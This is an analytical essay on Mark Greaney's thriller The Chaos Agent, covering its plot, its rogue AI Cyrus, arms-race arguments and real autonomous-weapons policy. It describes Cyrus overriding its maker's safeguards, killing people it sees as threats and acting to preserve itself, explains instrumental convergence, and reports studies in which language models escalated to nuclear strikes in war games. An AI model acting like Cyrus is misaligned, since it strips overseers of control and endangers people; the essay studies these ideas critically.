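# Mark Greaney's The Chaos Agent: Artificial Intelligence in a Gray Man Thriller

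## What is The Chaos Agent, and what happens in it?

*The Chaos Agent* is a techno-thriller by the American novelist Mark Greaney, published on 20 February 2024 by Berkley, an imprint of Penguin Random House. At about 560 pages, it is the thirteenth novel about Court Gentry, a former CIA operative turned assassin for hire who is known as the Gray Man. In the book, a client called Cyrus is having the world's leading experts on AI and robotics murdered. Cyrus passes for human but turns out to be an AI created by the billionaire Anton Hinton. The story begins four months after the end of *Burner* (2023), and its last pages set up *Midnight Black* (February 2025).

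### Greaney and his research

Greaney, a Memphis native, earned degrees in international relations and political science, spent ten years as a waiter and bartender, and was working at a medical-device company when his first Gray Man novel appeared in 2009. His editor also edited Tom Clancy, whose books about the CIA officer Jack Ryan had made the techno-thriller a mass-market genre. After his second novel, Greaney learned that Clancy wanted him as a co-author. In *Gray Man writer Greaney pens latest in series, talks new film adaptation*, a feature from the Minnesota radio station KAXE, he recalled being "just terrified of the prospect." They wrote three Jack Ryan novels together before Clancy died in October 2013. Greaney wrote four more without him and left the series in 2017. Netflix released a film of *The Gray Man* in 2022, with Ryan Gosling as Gentry.

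By the thirteenth Gray Man book, Greaney was running short of opponents. He told KAXE that there are "only so many peer villains you can go up against", and he had noticed billionaires with enormous AI laboratories and governments that wanted to steal from them. He gave Cooper much the same account in *Mark Greaney* (2024) and added that he liked the idea of a private company making something dangerous.

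Greaney usually prepares by travelling and training with weapons. He visited Guatemala and Mexico for this book, but did most of his research by reading and watching television and videos. He told Belsky, in *Fighting the Robot Apocalypse*, that he had read a couple of nonfiction books about AI and "lots of articles and features". He told Cooper he had used television programmes, a few books about "AI run amok" and, for the robot and drone scenes, a lot of videos. In a podcast interview on Buzzsprout, he said he had deliberately concentrated on AI's dark side. That approach is sensible for a thriller, but it doesn't amount to a survey of the field.

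Greaney told BookTrib (2024) that the computing power used to build AI had grown by 10 billion percent since 2010 and was doubling every six months, a statistic that stuck with him. The two figures roughly agree, since 10 billion percent is a hundred-million-fold increase, and doubling twice a year produces that in a little over thirteen years. He also said that every machine in the book exists at least as a prototype. The twists made the book hard to write, he said, and he had meant it to be shorter.

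### The terms the plot depends on

Much of the technical explanation comes from Jim Pace, a CIA officer who briefs his colleagues on why anyone would want these scientists dead. Webb (2024), in *Book Review*, instead places Pace in the Defense Department. The victims work on lethal autonomous weapons, or LAWs. Webb quotes the novel's definition of these as weapons that can "search for, decide to engage, and then engage a target" with no human interaction.

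With a human in the loop, by contrast, a person must approve each lethal action before the weapon carries it out. Greaney's characters tend to speak of a human "in the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In one character's version of US policy, quoted in Goodreads' *The Chaos Agent Quotes*, a weapon may have "autonomous characteristics", but a person has to take part somewhere in the decision to kill.

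Pace says an army would want to remove the person who approves each shot because of first-mover advantage, the gain that goes to the side that acts before its enemy. Soldiers describe combat as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), and the side that completes the loop faster usually wins. A human who must look at a screen and approve the shot slows the loop down. Pace tells the meeting that without that human, "your speed will outmatch your enemy," and Watkins, the CIA's deputy director for operations, adds that you win as a result.

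Pace also uses the phrase "artificial general superintelligence". The novel describes this as "machines that think like humans, albeit better, faster, and utterly without remorse", and uses the term "synthetic sentience" too. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. That definition concerns only ability, so a system could meet it whether or not it felt anything, including remorse.

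### The plot

The first chapter, excerpted in Random House's *The Chaos Agent* (2024), opens at seven on a Saturday morning above Panajachel, a town on Lake Atitlán in Guatemala. Six small quadcopters are flying at three hundred feet, on routes that a pilot in a rented van planned with the help of AI. Their onboard software compares every face in the streets with a target's. In a fraction of a second, it rules out three women making tortillas. It takes longer to rule out an old man with a vending cart, because his cowboy hat hides the area around his eyes, where the software gets most of its data. It misses a blonde woman on a balcony because the wet towels she is hanging out block the camera.

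Zoya Zakharova, once an officer of Russia's foreign intelligence service, is now Court's partner. The two have spent four months on the run through South and Central America. They sleep on the floor of a closet and put backpacks under the blankets of both beds to look like sleeping bodies. Court has insomnia and feels trapped, but Zoya would happily stay for weeks.

Accounts differ on whom the drones are after. The excerpt doesn't name the target. Webb and Kirkus Reviews, in *The Chaos Agent*, think the drones are searching for the couple. But according to the publisher's description, assassins come after Court and Zoya because somebody sees them with an old acquaintance of hers, who has come to offer them a job. This account makes better sense of what follows, so the drones were probably looking for him and found her too.

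The second chapter moves to a golf course in Palo Alto, where Richard Watt is playing with three young technology executives. Watt directs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use. He drives off the eighth tee and falls dead with a bullet through the chest. The shooter, firing from a hospital 712 metres away, is Scott Kincaid, a contract killer code-named Lancer, though Watt's bodyguards wonder whether it was the Gray Man. Kincaid is a former Navy SEAL who once stood trial for killing civilians and escaped prison. Greaney told Belsky that he meant Lancer as "a human form of these robots", just as cold-blooded. As Lancer drives away, he lowers his face mask to drink a Coke, and a traffic camera captures his face.

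Other experts are dying at the same time. A car accident in Japan, a drowning in Seoul and a home invasion in Boston all turn out to be murders. Kirkus Reviews counts ten dead in 34 hours, while Webb says the killings take place over 36 hours. No lone assassin could kill that many people across several countries in that time.

In Guatemala, Zoya secretly meets her visitor, an old family friend called "Uncle Slava", but Court doubles back and catches her. Slava wants her help in getting a Russian engineer out of Mexico City before the killers reach him. The engineer knows about an AI weapon that could choose and attack targets on its own. Slava argues that sharing the technology would keep the peace, and Chapter 16's *Chaos Ensues* quotes him: "If both sides have the same tech, it won't be employed". Zoya suspects that Moscow simply wants the weapon. The couple turn him down, but Lancer attacks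 their apartment anyway and chases them to a marina, where they shoot their way out and escape by boat. Lancer then goes to Mexico City and kills both Slava and the engineer.

The Real Book Spy's *Featured Review* (2024) says Lancer was sent by the Russians, who have a capture-or-kill order out on the couple, and Apple Books' review of *The Chaos Agent* calls him "a Russia-backed assassin". Publishers Weekly's *The Chaos Agent* (2023) instead names his employer as the "criminal mastermind Cyrus", as does a reader who retold the whole plot, including the ending, on Goodreads' page for *The Chaos Agent* (2024). His employer is almost certainly Cyrus. The Russian order does exist in the story, but it is a separate threat, and an early reviewer who wanted to protect the ending had good reason to mention only the Russians. Lancer also believes that Cyrus is a criminal mastermind. He takes orders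 from a client he has never met, as do the technicians in Singapore who run his surveillance, and none of them knows why the targets have to die.

At the CIA, Pace gets the job of finding out. He sets off for the murder scenes with a paramilitary team under officer Chris Travers, and finds a list of targets that includes Anton Hinton, an inventor and software magnate. Hinton has just survived an attack in Oxford that killed his head of security. Hinton's deputy, the former British special forces soldier Gareth Wren, hires Zack Hightower, who used to lead Court's CIA team, as the new head of security. They retreat to Hinton's laboratory in Cuba, where a second attack also fails.

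Court, meanwhile, has recognised Lancer as a former colleague. He telephones Sir Donald Fitzroy, the retired British spy who used to find him contracts, and learns that Lancer now gets work through another Englishman, Jack Tudor. Fitzroy arranges a meeting at Tudor's house in Tulum, on Mexico's Caribbean coast, and brings Court and Zoya as his bodyguards. Robots attack them there. The robots in the book include six-rotor drones with bombs and four-legged machines with rifles on their backs. In the couple's first fight with them, Court assures Zoya that the robots are not bulletproof, then shoots one squarely between the two cameras that look like eyes. It keeps coming, and he admits he was wrong. Greaney told Belsky that this was one of the first scenes he wrote, because he wanted readers to be there when the pair grasp what they are facing and have no plan. Tudor dies and Fitzroy ends up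 in hospital. Court and Zoya escape with a piece of circuit board from a robot that Zoya has disabled.

The circuit board joins the two halves of the plot. Court takes it to Bogotá, to his old boss Matthew Hanley, whom the CIA has sidelined as deputy station chief there. Hanley passes it to Pace, who traces it to a Hong Kong manufacturer that has shipped parts to Florida and Singapore and has a third shipment on its way to Cuba. In Singapore, meanwhile, Cyrus has used its robots to kill the staff of its own operations centre. At the port of Havana, Travers's men open the third shipment and find more robots in pieces. While they work, Cyrus sends Lancer to kill Pace, and Court shadows Lancer. The Unseen Library's *The Chaos Agent by Mark Greaney* (2024) calls the sequence one of the book's best, with the two men moving around each other, one to protect Pace and the other to kill him. It ends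 when Cuban police arrest Lancer.

Zoya captures the pilot who has been flying the surveillance drones, and the pilot's story leads them to discover that Cyrus is Hinton's AI. According to Kirkus Reviews, it runs on 800 IBM mainframes. Hinton keeps it in a Cold War Soviet listening station that he has turned into his laboratory. He says he wants machines to do the fighting so that human wars can end. He plans to upload Cyrus to servers in China and has been building an army of robots for it to command.

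It is less clear who is responsible for the murders. Cyrus had come to see Hinton's peers in the AI industry as a threat and ordered their deaths. According to the reader's summary on Goodreads, however, Hinton orchestrates the whole campaign and fakes the attempts on his own life. Another reviewer there, Stacy DeBroff, says "some combination" of the two is in charge. Her reading seems the safest, because Hinton must know about the real attacks if he stages attacks on himself, but by the end Cyrus is plainly doing things that Hinton has not asked for.

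The finale is long, and more than one reader admitted to skimming it or tiring of it. Pace, Travers, Court and Zoya raid the laboratory with three CIA paramilitary teams and fight their way through the robots. Hightower learns what his employer is doing and switches to their side. When the Cuban army advances on the site, Cyrus overrides Hinton's safeguards and attacks the soldiers. Pace, Travers and Zoya corner Hinton in the server room. Pace first demands that Hinton cancel the upload to China and send Cyrus to American servers instead. He later destroys the room, which deletes Cyrus and stops every robot at once. Hightower kills Wren in a struggle.

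Hinton's personal assistant, Kimmie Lin, then turns out to be a Chinese military officer and takes Zoya prisoner. Court blames Hinton. Hightower shoots Hinton dead, according to the Goodreads summary so that the United States can't have him either.

Several reviewers call the ending a cliffhanger. When Cooper asked him about this, Greaney disagreed, saying that the AI story is over by then and the last twenty-five pages start something new. China hands Zoya to Russia in what SuperSummary's guide to *Midnight Black* calls a spy swap, and Court goes back to Hanley in Bogotá to plan her rescue.

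## How does the novel portray its AI, the man who built it and the states that want it?

For most of the book, Cyrus is a client whom nobody has met. It hires people who already work for strangers, pays them and tells them whom to find. Lancer gets his contracts through a broker, Jack Tudor, and so does Martina Sommer, a former German police communications specialist who works in the Singapore operations centre. Neither expects to learn who the client is or what he wants, so his anonymity arouses no suspicion. According to the retelling on Goodreads, Sommer contacts Tudor because she wants to quit, and then goes missing. By killing Tudor and the Singapore staff, Cyrus eliminates many of the people who could have described how the operation ran.

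The most believable thing about the villain is that it relies on hired people. An AI without a body can have somebody killed if it has money, a way to send messages and people who don't ask questions, and the Gray Man series had been full of such people for twelve books. Greaney wrote Lancer as a human counterpart of the robots, and the hired crews are also a bit like machine parts, each doing one job without knowing its purpose. Greaney doesn't reveal the antagonist's identity until late, a choice the reviewer at The Unseen Library enjoyed, so readers have to judge Cyrus by its orders for most of the story, as its employees do.

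### Why Cyrus kills

A program's goal could lead it to kill computer scientists even if it had no malice toward them. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had explained why years before the novel. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an advanced system with almost any goal, even winning at chess, will tend to protect itself, guard its goal against changes and gather resources, unless its designers take care to prevent this. Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named the pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those help with nearly any final goal.

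An agent that predicts it can do nothing more for its goal once somebody switches it off has a reason to prevent that, whether the goal is world peace or a large supply of paper clips. It also has a reason to remove rivals, such as a researcher who might build a competing system with other aims or who understands this one well enough to disable it. But an agent that calculates well will also weigh the drawbacks of removing a rival, including the risk of provoking people who would otherwise have left it alone.

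Much of what Cyrus does fits. It treats Hinton's peers as threats and has them killed, silences its own staff, sends Lancer after the CIA officer who is tracing its robots, and overrides Hinton's safeguards when soldiers approach the building that houses it. SoBrief's machine-made summary of the novel adds that Cyrus had begun rewriting its own code to protect itself. That would fit best of all, but such summaries are weak evidence and no reviewer mentions it.

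Cyrus seems less like an agent trying to survive once the risks it takes are considered. Some of the murders look like accidents, as a careful agent would want, but a rifle shot on a Palo Alto golf course doesn't, and ten deaths in a day and a half make an investigation almost certain. That investigation leads to the server room. Cyrus also seems to have no second copy of itself, although an agent trying to survive would surely make one early.

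Greaney gave Cooper a simpler explanation. He said Cyrus is "aggressive" because AI in war-game simulations tends to attack, and he called this a vulnerability because the AI can make mistakes that hurt it. An agent following Omohundro's logic would use violence only where it helped, whereas an aggressive one would attack out of habit, even when it did better to wait. The battle in Cuba looks more like habit, since Cyrus turns its robots on the Cuban army and Pace's party reaches the servers in the confusion.

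None of the reviewers says what Cyrus was originally told to achieve. This is the biggest gap, because without knowing the goal we can't tell whether the murders served it. It is also unclear how Cyrus gets past the safeguards and whether it wants the transfer to China. An AI trying to survive would have good reason to seek a second home abroad, but the plan appears to be Hinton's.

### Who is the author of the killings?

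Cyrus is a rogue AI for the whole book if it ordered the deaths, but only at the end if Hinton ordered them. Publishers Weekly supports the first reading, saying Cyrus hires the assassin to get weaponized AI for its own ends. Another Goodreads reviewer, Jacqui, similarly describes an AI learning to "wrest control from its human masters". In the second reading, Hinton is the villain and Cyrus is his tool. Apple Books calls Hinton "a maniac with too much money" and doesn't mention Cyrus when describing the threat.

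The faked attempts on Hinton's life are the best evidence against him. They deflect suspicion by making him look like one of the victims, and they give him an excuse to withdraw to Cuba under heavy guard. If he staged the Oxford attack, he also let his own head of security die in it, and a man willing to do that would be capable of ordering his competitors' deaths.

Although Hinton is guilty, Cyrus is more than his tool. The list of targets grows to include Court and Zoya, who know nothing about robotics. Cyrus sends Lancer after them because a drone has seen Zoya with Slava. Most of this would make sense if Hinton wanted his rivals out of the way and Cyrus chose the methods, then added names of its own. No reviewer says this explicitly, though DeBroff, who blamed both of them, comes close. Belsky likewise describes a person trying to rule the world with AI, and then the worse possibility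 that the AI develops ideas of its own.

On this account, the story is about a man who gives an order and loses control of how far it goes. This reading also fits instrumental convergence better than either simple reading does. An AI told to keep its maker ahead could identify killing his competitors as a way to do so, without any malice.

### Anton Hinton

The cast list describes Hinton as an "entrepreneur, software developer, inventor, futurist" and the owner of Hinton Lab Group. Webb, writing for the website Criminal Element, wonders whether he is a fictional Elon Musk. That's a fair guess at the type, since the futuristic visions of technology moguls inspired Greaney's research, according to LanguaTalk's description of the podcast episode *Behind the Scenes of Mark Greaney's Latest Thrillers*. Hinton shares a surname with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who has become one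 of the best-known people warning about AI. But Greaney doesn't mention Geoffrey Hinton in his interviews with Cooper, Belsky, KAXE or BookTrib, and the name may be a coincidence.

Hinton is open about building an autonomous weapon, and The Real Book Spy says that "all signs" seem to point to him. His manner and his promise keep him from being an obvious villain. One Goodreads reader found him friendly, a man who wants to improve things for mankind and is "a bit misguided". According to Kirkus Reviews, he promises that machines will take over the fighting and do it with perfect judgment. The reviewer responds with "What could possibly go wrong?", a deliberate cliché.

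His dealings with China are harder to reconcile with the promise of ending war. DeBroff thinks he may be selling to the highest bidder, and the reader who retold the plot says outright that he means to sell. SoBrief instead describes him as using China as an "unwitting pawn" in a new world order. His talk of ending war would fit either motive, and the reviews leave it unclear which is his. China also plays an active part, with an officer working as his personal assistant.

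### Three arguments about an arms race

One of the novel's characters, Dr Vera Ryder, is an AI ethicist, but reviewers pass over her. The arguments they repeat come from a Russian agent, a CIA officer and an arms builder, who all have something to gain.

Slava argues that the weapon would be a deterrent because neither side would use it if both had it. By his account, quoted in Chapter 16, it would need only a nanosecond to decide what to attack and would work without human oversight. Nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent, deter because each side can hide enough of them, for instance in submarines, to retaliate after even the worst first strike, so striking first gains nothing.

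It's doubtful that this carries over. Both sides in the First World War soon had machine guns and military aircraft, and both used them. Deterrence requires an attacker to expect unbearable punishment, so the victim has to know whom to punish. In the novel, ten people die across several countries and the CIA can't say who is responsible. Slava also assumes that there are two sides. According to a line from the book quoted on Goodreads, "No technology remains in the hands of the nation that created it." If so, Slava is right that the weapon will spread, but it will spread beyond Moscow too. In this story a private businessman gets the weapon first, then his program starts making its own decisions, and nobody has a theory of how to deter such a program.

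Pace argues that removing the human brings speed, and that speed wins. He is explaining why somebody would build such a thing, not necessarily recommending it. He is probably right about a single fight, and Hightower ruefully agrees that "action beats reaction."

But an army that removes the person who approves each shot keeps its lead only until its enemy does the same. Then neither side has a person left to catch mistakes. Speed also helps only if the decisions are good. Webb quotes a line credited to Napoleon, that the winner on a chaotic battlefield is whoever controls the chaos, "both his own and the enemies," and Hinton, who has the fastest weapon in the book, can't control his own.

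Slava and Pace can't both be right about what happens when two enemies have the weapon, because Slava's view requires that attacking first brings no advantage, and Pace describes a world in which it does. An invented scale can illustrate the difference, with the harm a war does to one country running from 0 (no war) to 10 (ruin).

| What happens | Cost if Slava is right | Cost if Pace is right |
|---|---|---|
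| Nobody attacks | 0 | 0 |
| We attack first | 10 | 1 |
| The enemy attacks first | 10 | 10 |
| Both attack at once | 10 | 5 |

In Slava's column, a country that attacks always loses 10, so it does at least as well by waiting, whatever it thinks the enemy will do. In Pace's column, the better choice depends on the probability *p* that the country assigns to an enemy attack. If it waits, it loses 10*p* on average. If it attacks, it loses 1 if the enemy was going to wait and 5 if the enemy was going to attack, which averages 1 + 4*p*. Attacking is therefore the better choice once *p* rises above one in six. Two countries that don't want a war can still start one if each suspects that the other might attack. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which pushes *p* up. The economist Thomas Schelling described this trap in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it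 the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Pace could be right about each battle and Slava about the war if both countries kept enough machines in reserve to survive a first strike. Neither man mentions this condition, and removing people from the decision makes it harder to rely on, because leaders lose the minutes in which they might discover that an alarm was false. In the podcast description on LanguaTalk, Greaney compares today's American-Chinese AI race to the space race, but the stakes are higher in Pace's version, where the country that comes second loses the war rather than prestige.

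Hinton's argument is the most attractive of the three, and it is partly right. A robot that takes a soldier's place in a firefight may save that soldier's life, and it won't shoot out of panic or revenge. But for machines to end human war, they would have to fight only each other, and the losing country would have to accept the result. It would have little reason to, because it could still send people to fight, as governments have often done after losing nearly everything else. Robots might also make wars easier to start, since a leader who risks only equipment has fewer deaths to justify.

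Greaney also rejects the idea that an AI would have perfect judgment. When Cooper brought up Israel's practice of warning people in Gaza before bombing and suggested that an AI wouldn't do this, Greaney agreed, saying that AI "does not have any judgement or morality." His plot reflects this view. The machines were supposed to spare people, but they spend most of the book killing them. They attack Court and Zoya, the technicians in Singapore and the Cuban army.

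Hinton's idea of peace also differs from Slava's. Slava wants two owners who frighten each other into restraint. Killing the other experts and moving Cyrus to Chinese servers would bring the world closer to a single owner, whom nobody could restrain.

### Pace's choice

When Pace has Hinton cornered, he tells him to cancel the upload and send Cyrus to American servers. This follows from Pace's own briefing. If the first side to field such a weapon wins, the worst outcome is that China gets it, and the safest is that America does. DeBroff notes that the United States wants the technology for itself, and Kirkus Reviews quotes Hightower cheering for America on the question of who will get it. So the heroes start out wanting what the Russians and the Chinese want. Reviewers mention no government in the book that tries to negotiate a limit. The only restraint they mention is the American policy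 of keeping a person in the kill chain. To use Cyrus, the United States would have to change either the policy or Cyrus itself.

The reviews don't explain why Pace changes his mind, but the situation gives him a good reason. Minutes earlier, Cyrus has overridden its designer's safeguards. Moving it to Virginia or Maryland would change who owned the computers but wouldn't make Cyrus any more obedient. Pace's argument about speed assumes that whoever has the weapon can control it. Without that control, having it first is no advantage, and Pace is right to destroy it.

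Pace's decision has a drawback even by his own standards, because China or anyone else may build another Cyrus. The servers held only one copy of the idea, and Hinton carried much of it in his head. If Hightower shoots Hinton to keep him from the Americans, as the Goodreads retelling has it, he takes Pace's decision to its conclusion, rather more ruthlessly than Pace did. Even so, a manufacturer in Hong Kong knows how to make the parts, and a Chinese officer has spent a good while at Hinton's side. Pace has delayed a second Cyrus, perhaps for a long time, since so many of the people who could rebuild it are dead.

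### Greaney's opinions

Greaney's view of AI is gloomier than his novel's ending. He told Cooper that he is "fatalistic" about AI, which is coming "whether we want it to or not", though he also thinks it might cure cancer and that everything depends on how people use it. He told Belsky that we may be building something that "might decide humans are the enemy", which is roughly what Cyrus decides. He told BookTrib that people who dismiss AI because it makes mistakes are "missing the point", since the technology is in its infancy.

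Private laboratories worry Greaney in particular. Cooper asked him why the novel opens with a quotation from Albert Einstein. SoBrief gives the wording as "It has become appallingly obvious that our technology has exceeded our humanity," which is widely attributed to Einstein, though he probably never said it. Greaney answered that Einstein was talking about the nuclear age, then turned to the heads of AI companies. He said they had told Congress they were scared of what their own companies were developing and had asked for regulation, but had fought some of the rules proposed in England. He added that people had asked whether they could build the technology, but "no one asked if they should do it."

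Einstein's history suits the novel better than the quotation does. In 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take atomic research seriously, partly because he feared Germany would get a bomb first, and he later regretted it. Pace reasons the same way in the server room, then has second thoughts.

Greaney's fatalism is hard to reconcile with his complaint, because asking whether anyone should build AI won't achieve much if it is coming regardless. He thinks "regulations will help", and mentions the American export controls on advanced chips. Yet in his own plot the laboratory is in Cuba, beyond the reach of American and British rules. He scorns the Google employees who refused to work on software for analysing military drone footage, and says their protest killed the project. In fact, Google withdrew and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, which supports his fatalism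 better than his own version does.

He also agreed with Cooper that AI resembles biological weapons, which every country denies pursuing. The comparison offers some hope, because most countries have joined a treaty banning biological weapons, although the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme.

His most useful remark is one he had read somewhere: "If a scenario cannot be anticipated, then we cannot test it." Taken literally, this is too strong, because engineers can find failures nobody predicted by feeding a system random or hostile inputs, and they can limit what it is able to do so that a surprise does less damage. But these methods are hard to rely on in war, because the other side is looking for the case the testers missed. Court makes much the same point in the Random House excerpt when Zoya assures him that their precautions are working, and he tells her that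 "the enemy gets a vote, too." Hinton could have tested Cyrus for years without knowing whether its judgment was perfect, and he finds out when the Cuban army marches on his laboratory.

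## How close are the novel's weapons and its disobedient AI to what exists?

Greaney maintains that he made up very little. He told Cooper that "there is no science fiction" in the book because all of its technology exists or is emerging. Kirkus Reviews calls the set-up science fiction, pointing to the hexacopters with bombs, the robot dogs with rifles and Cyrus. Both could be right, since "emerging" covers a wide range and the robot dogs may be much closer to what exists than an AI that murders its maker's rivals. Greaney also admitted to BookTrib that he might have put some of the technology to uses that "nefarious actors" hadn't tried yet.

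### The machines

The novel's portrayal of drones searching Panajachel for a face is plausible but optimistic. By 2023 the US Air Force had hired RealNetworks, a Seattle software company, to put face recognition on small drones for special operations. The main difficulty is distance. From three hundred feet, a 4K camera with a wide lens covers about 150 metres of ground, which leaves roughly four pixels for the width of a face, and recognition software generally needs dozens. A zoom lens that narrows the view to 13 metres provides nearly fifty, but then each drone has to search the street a few doorways at a time. It also has to view people from the side, because their faces are mostly hidden from directly above. In the novel these drones only find people, and Lancer, a human, decides whether to shoot and does the shooting.

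Robot dogs armed with rifles existed before the book. Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, exhibited one at an army trade show in Washington in October 2021, and Chinese soldiers demonstrated their own during exercises with Cambodia in May 2024. American Marines were testing a gun mount for such robots that year. Its software could pick out a target and follow it, but a remote operator had to make the decision to fire. None of these demonstrations involved a group of robots fighting through a building on their own, as Cyrus's robots do in Cuba.

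The explosive hexacopters are the most ordinary of the three. Ukraine has used large six-rotor bombers for years, and Russian soldiers nicknamed them Baba Yaga, after the witch. Drones of all kinds now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

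Jamming gives both armies a reason to remove some of those people, because a drone that loses its radio link usually crashes or drifts away unless software can finish the flight. Target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS is inconsistent about full autonomy. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later, while urging the Pentagon to hurry, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The earlier, more careful statement is probably more accurate. But a weapon that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a human decision is a LAW even if it doesn't plan its own mission. Ukrainian military intelligence studied the V2U in 2025 and described it as able to search for and select targets by itself. If that's accurate, one of the novel's central fears had come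 true in a cheap propeller drone within about a year of publication.

Greaney was perceptive in making the program that commands the robots more important than the robots. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and coordinates them with software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta combines drone video with satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through chatbots. People still choose the targets, but CSIS expects such software to start choosing them before long. When it does, CSIS wants the Pentagon to count the software itself as an autonomous weapon, a category that would include Cyrus.

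The AI's hardware is less realistic. Banks and airlines use IBM mainframes to process transactions, whereas AI laboratories train and run large models on graphics processors or similar chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. Cuba, whose national grid collapsed several times in 2024 and 2025, would be an odd place for such a data centre. A trained model is also a set of files that a laboratory can copy to other machines, so Pace probably would not have destroyed every copy by destroying one room. The robots all stop at that moment because they depend on a remote computer, a weakness that armies are trying to remove from their drones.

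### Does a person have to decide?

US policy does not forbid weapons without a human being in the kill chain, though one of the novel's characters, quoted on Goodreads, insists that it "unequivocally" does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the relevant policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. The primer adds that news reports often get this wrong, and Greaney may have picked up the error from them.

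The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took its current form a year before the novel appeared. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. In 2018 the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise this judgment by studying the area, deciding that the weapon is suitable and switching it on. The weapon may then select and attack targets by itself, without anyone approving each shot.

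In the United States, three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three have to approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the Pentagon now has to tell Congress about any waiver. Some defensive weapons don't need the review if an operator supervises them and they shoot at objects such as incoming missiles. The Navy's Phalanx guns have worked roughly this way since 1980.

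The character's next sentence, that a person must take part "somewhere" in the decision, is more accurate, at least if turning the weapon on counts. The Pentagon could field a robot army like Hinton's without breaking its own policy, if the machines passed their tests, complied with the laws of war and got the required signatures. The earlier mistake therefore affects the argument about speed that Pace makes at the CIA, because it sounds as though America has barred itself from removing the human while its enemies are free to do so.

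In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for AI that officials can monitor and correct, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption. It also tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling or secretly altering AI systems that troops depend on. This would rule out a supplier like Hinton, who keeps control of his product, but it would help little if the product stopped obeying him.

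*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a weapon down, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the House version left far more to the Pentagon's discretion.

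The Pentagon is also expanding and reorganising its work on autonomous weapons. Its autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should begin operating by October 2027. Owen West, who is in charge of setting it up, took leave from his job as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the same job Richard Watt holds in the novel when Lancer shoots him on the eighth tee.

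The novel differs most from reality in the relationship between the government and the AI maker. In the book, Hinton wants to build an autonomous weapon, and the CIA wants it. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to permit all lawful uses of them, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that, as of April, the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

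Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. About thirty countries want a ban, the United States doesn't, and the forum works by consensus, so one objector can block an agreement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reported that in March 2026 several states were still pressing for binding language on human judgment and control, and that opinions remained far apart. On 21 November the governments agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to produce a text and that nobody has settled whether it will bind anyone. Two years is a long time given how quickly the drones in Ukraine are changing. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement,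 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

### Dogfights, war games and Google

To support his picture of AI, Greaney said in his interview with Cooper that AI had "clobbered US pilots in simulators", with the human never getting a shot off. This is nearly right, but there was only one pilot. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials contest. A program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, came first among eight entries and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot never landed a hit.

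The conditions helped the program, because the fights were at close range with guns only and it always had its opponent's exact position, which no real pilot has. It also tended to fire while flying head-on at the other aircraft, a tactic that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. Research has since moved to real aircraft. In 2023 an AI-controlled F-16 with safety pilots on board flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The Air Force didn't announce who won.

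His remark that AI attacks in war games has better support, though the evidence comes from games that have little to do with robots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put copies of one language model in charge of eight imaginary countries. For fourteen turns, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting situations. Every model escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been through the usual safety training.

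Those models are now out of date, but newer ones also escalate in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models bluffed and tried to guess what their opponents believed, and GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained except in games with a deadline. So their behaviour depended on the situation, whereas Greaney describes Cyrus as aggressive by temperament.

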